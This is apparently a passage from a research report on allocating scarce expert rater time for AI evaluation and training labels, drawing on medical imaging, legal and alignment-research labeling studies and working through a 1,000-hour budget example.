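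Predicting disagreement and predicting which labels will improve a model most are different tasks, but both require an easily obtained signal of where expert time is needed. Such a signal seems harder to find for open-ended writing than for photographs. Experts may also be unable to settle the items that a model predicts with the least confidence, so the labels for those items may be unusually noisy. A developer who uses active learning still needs a random sample for testing, because a test made only of hard items is a poor measure of ordinary performance.

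Physicians split on 28% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13% of other cases. Uncertainty in the medicine itself made no difference. Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but it is cheap to fix. A developer should make sure that an experiment plan states its budget and purpose before paying a third person to assess it.

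### A small expert test set and cheaper labels for training

Krause and colleagues had about 1.67 million photographs for training, far too many for specialists to regrade, so they used existing grades from screening centres and from the ophthalmologists in the earlier study. They had retina specialists adjudicate only 3,737 photographs, 0.22% of the total, and used these to choose between versions of the model.

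On the separate set of 1,813 photographs, the new model scored 0.986, up from 0.942 for the old one, on the same scale from guessing to perfect. The paper attributes much of the improvement to the small adjudicated set, but the new model also used more photographs, sharper images and a newer type of network, so the study can't show how much each change contributed.

There is better evidence that adjudicated labels help developers notice improvements. Sharper images raised the score for detecting even mild disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when the answer key was the specialists' adjudicated grades, but the score barely changed when the key was their majority vote. A developer with only the vote might have decided that sharper images weren't worth the extra computing.

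### Dividing 1,000 hours

Suppose a developer has 1,000 rater-hours and wants preference labels for pairs of experiment plans. An ordinary rater takes half an hour per pair and is right 80% of the time, which corresponds to the 68% agreement the TASTE researchers reached when they were strongly confident. A senior rater takes an hour and is right 90% of the time. These accuracies and times, and the split below, are assumptions.

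| Use | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rating guide, run a pilot and practise | 100 | Ten raters with ten hours each |
| Build the test set | 300 | 216 pairs |
| Label pairs for training | 500 | 1,000 pairs with one rating each |
| Test the model's new output later in training | 100 | 72 pairs |

The 216 pairs come from this calculation:

1. Two ordinary raters judge each pair, which takes 1 hour.
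2. They disagree on 32% of pairs, and a senior rater settles those, which adds an average of 0.32 hours.
3. The senior rater also audits a random 10% of the other 68%, which adds 0.07 hours.
4. Each pair therefore takes 1.39 hours, and 300 ÷ 1.39 = 216.

A model's score on 216 pairs has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, compared with about ten for TASTE's 92 pairs. The margin for the 72 later pairs is nearly 12 points, so they would reveal only a large fall in quality. Senior raters supply about 112 of the 1,000 hours. If they judged every pair alone, the same budget would cover only 1,000 pairs, and nobody would check their judgments.

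The pilot should come first because the plan works badly if raters rarely agree. TASTE found 53% agreement before discussion. At that rate, senior raters would have to settle 47% of the test pairs, and about 27% of the labels the raters agreed on would be wrong. The 1,000 training labels would be worth about 60 perfect ones, compared with 360 at 68% agreement. The developer would learn this from the pilot before using the other 900 hours.

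### What carries over to alignment research

The rules about where to put extra labels should carry over to alignment research, because they depend on how errors average out, not on the subject being labeled. The practice of using junior raters should carry over too. Gulshan and colleagues found that trainees graded no worse than licensed ophthalmologists, although only three trainees graded more than 1,000 photographs.

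CUAD's long training for raters is harder to copy. It made sense because the students then looked for the same 41 kinds of clause in hundreds of contracts. Giving ten alignment raters the same 70 to 100 hours would use up most or all of the budget in the example. Alignment research also varies more than contracts do, so the rules for judging an interpretability experiment may be of little use for judging a safety case.

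Medicine can often check a label against a biopsy, a better scan or what later happened to the patient. The retinal projects used expert opinion, but for swelling at the centre of the retina they could have used a scan that measures it directly. A biopsy still has to be read by a person. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis about 75% of the time, and only 48% for borderline cases.

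Law is closer to alignment in this respect. Yang and colleagues didn't use court results as an answer key, because the facts or the law can decide a case regardless of how good the brief is. Their lawyers matched the majority judgment of their colleagues 66% of the time, which is similar to the rate for the TASTE researchers at their most confident. Evidence from law about how to collect judgments therefore probably deserves more weight than evidence from retinal photographs, even though the medical studies are much larger.

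The large medical specialties have tens of thousands of members worldwide, so HealthBench could recruit 262 physicians without noticeably reducing the supply. That is more people than the central estimate for the entire strict alignment pool. Medical specialists can be just as scarce locally, though. Thailand has about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, so nurses and technicians do some of the grading there. But the Thai study could also bring in specialists from India and the United States, while alignment research has no other pool to recruit from.

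Retinal grades can stay useful for years because training a model on earlier photographs doesn't make later ones harder to grade, and contract labels can last as long. The experiment plans a model writes change as it trains, so its developer has to keep some specialist hours back for the later plans, like the last 100 hours in the example.
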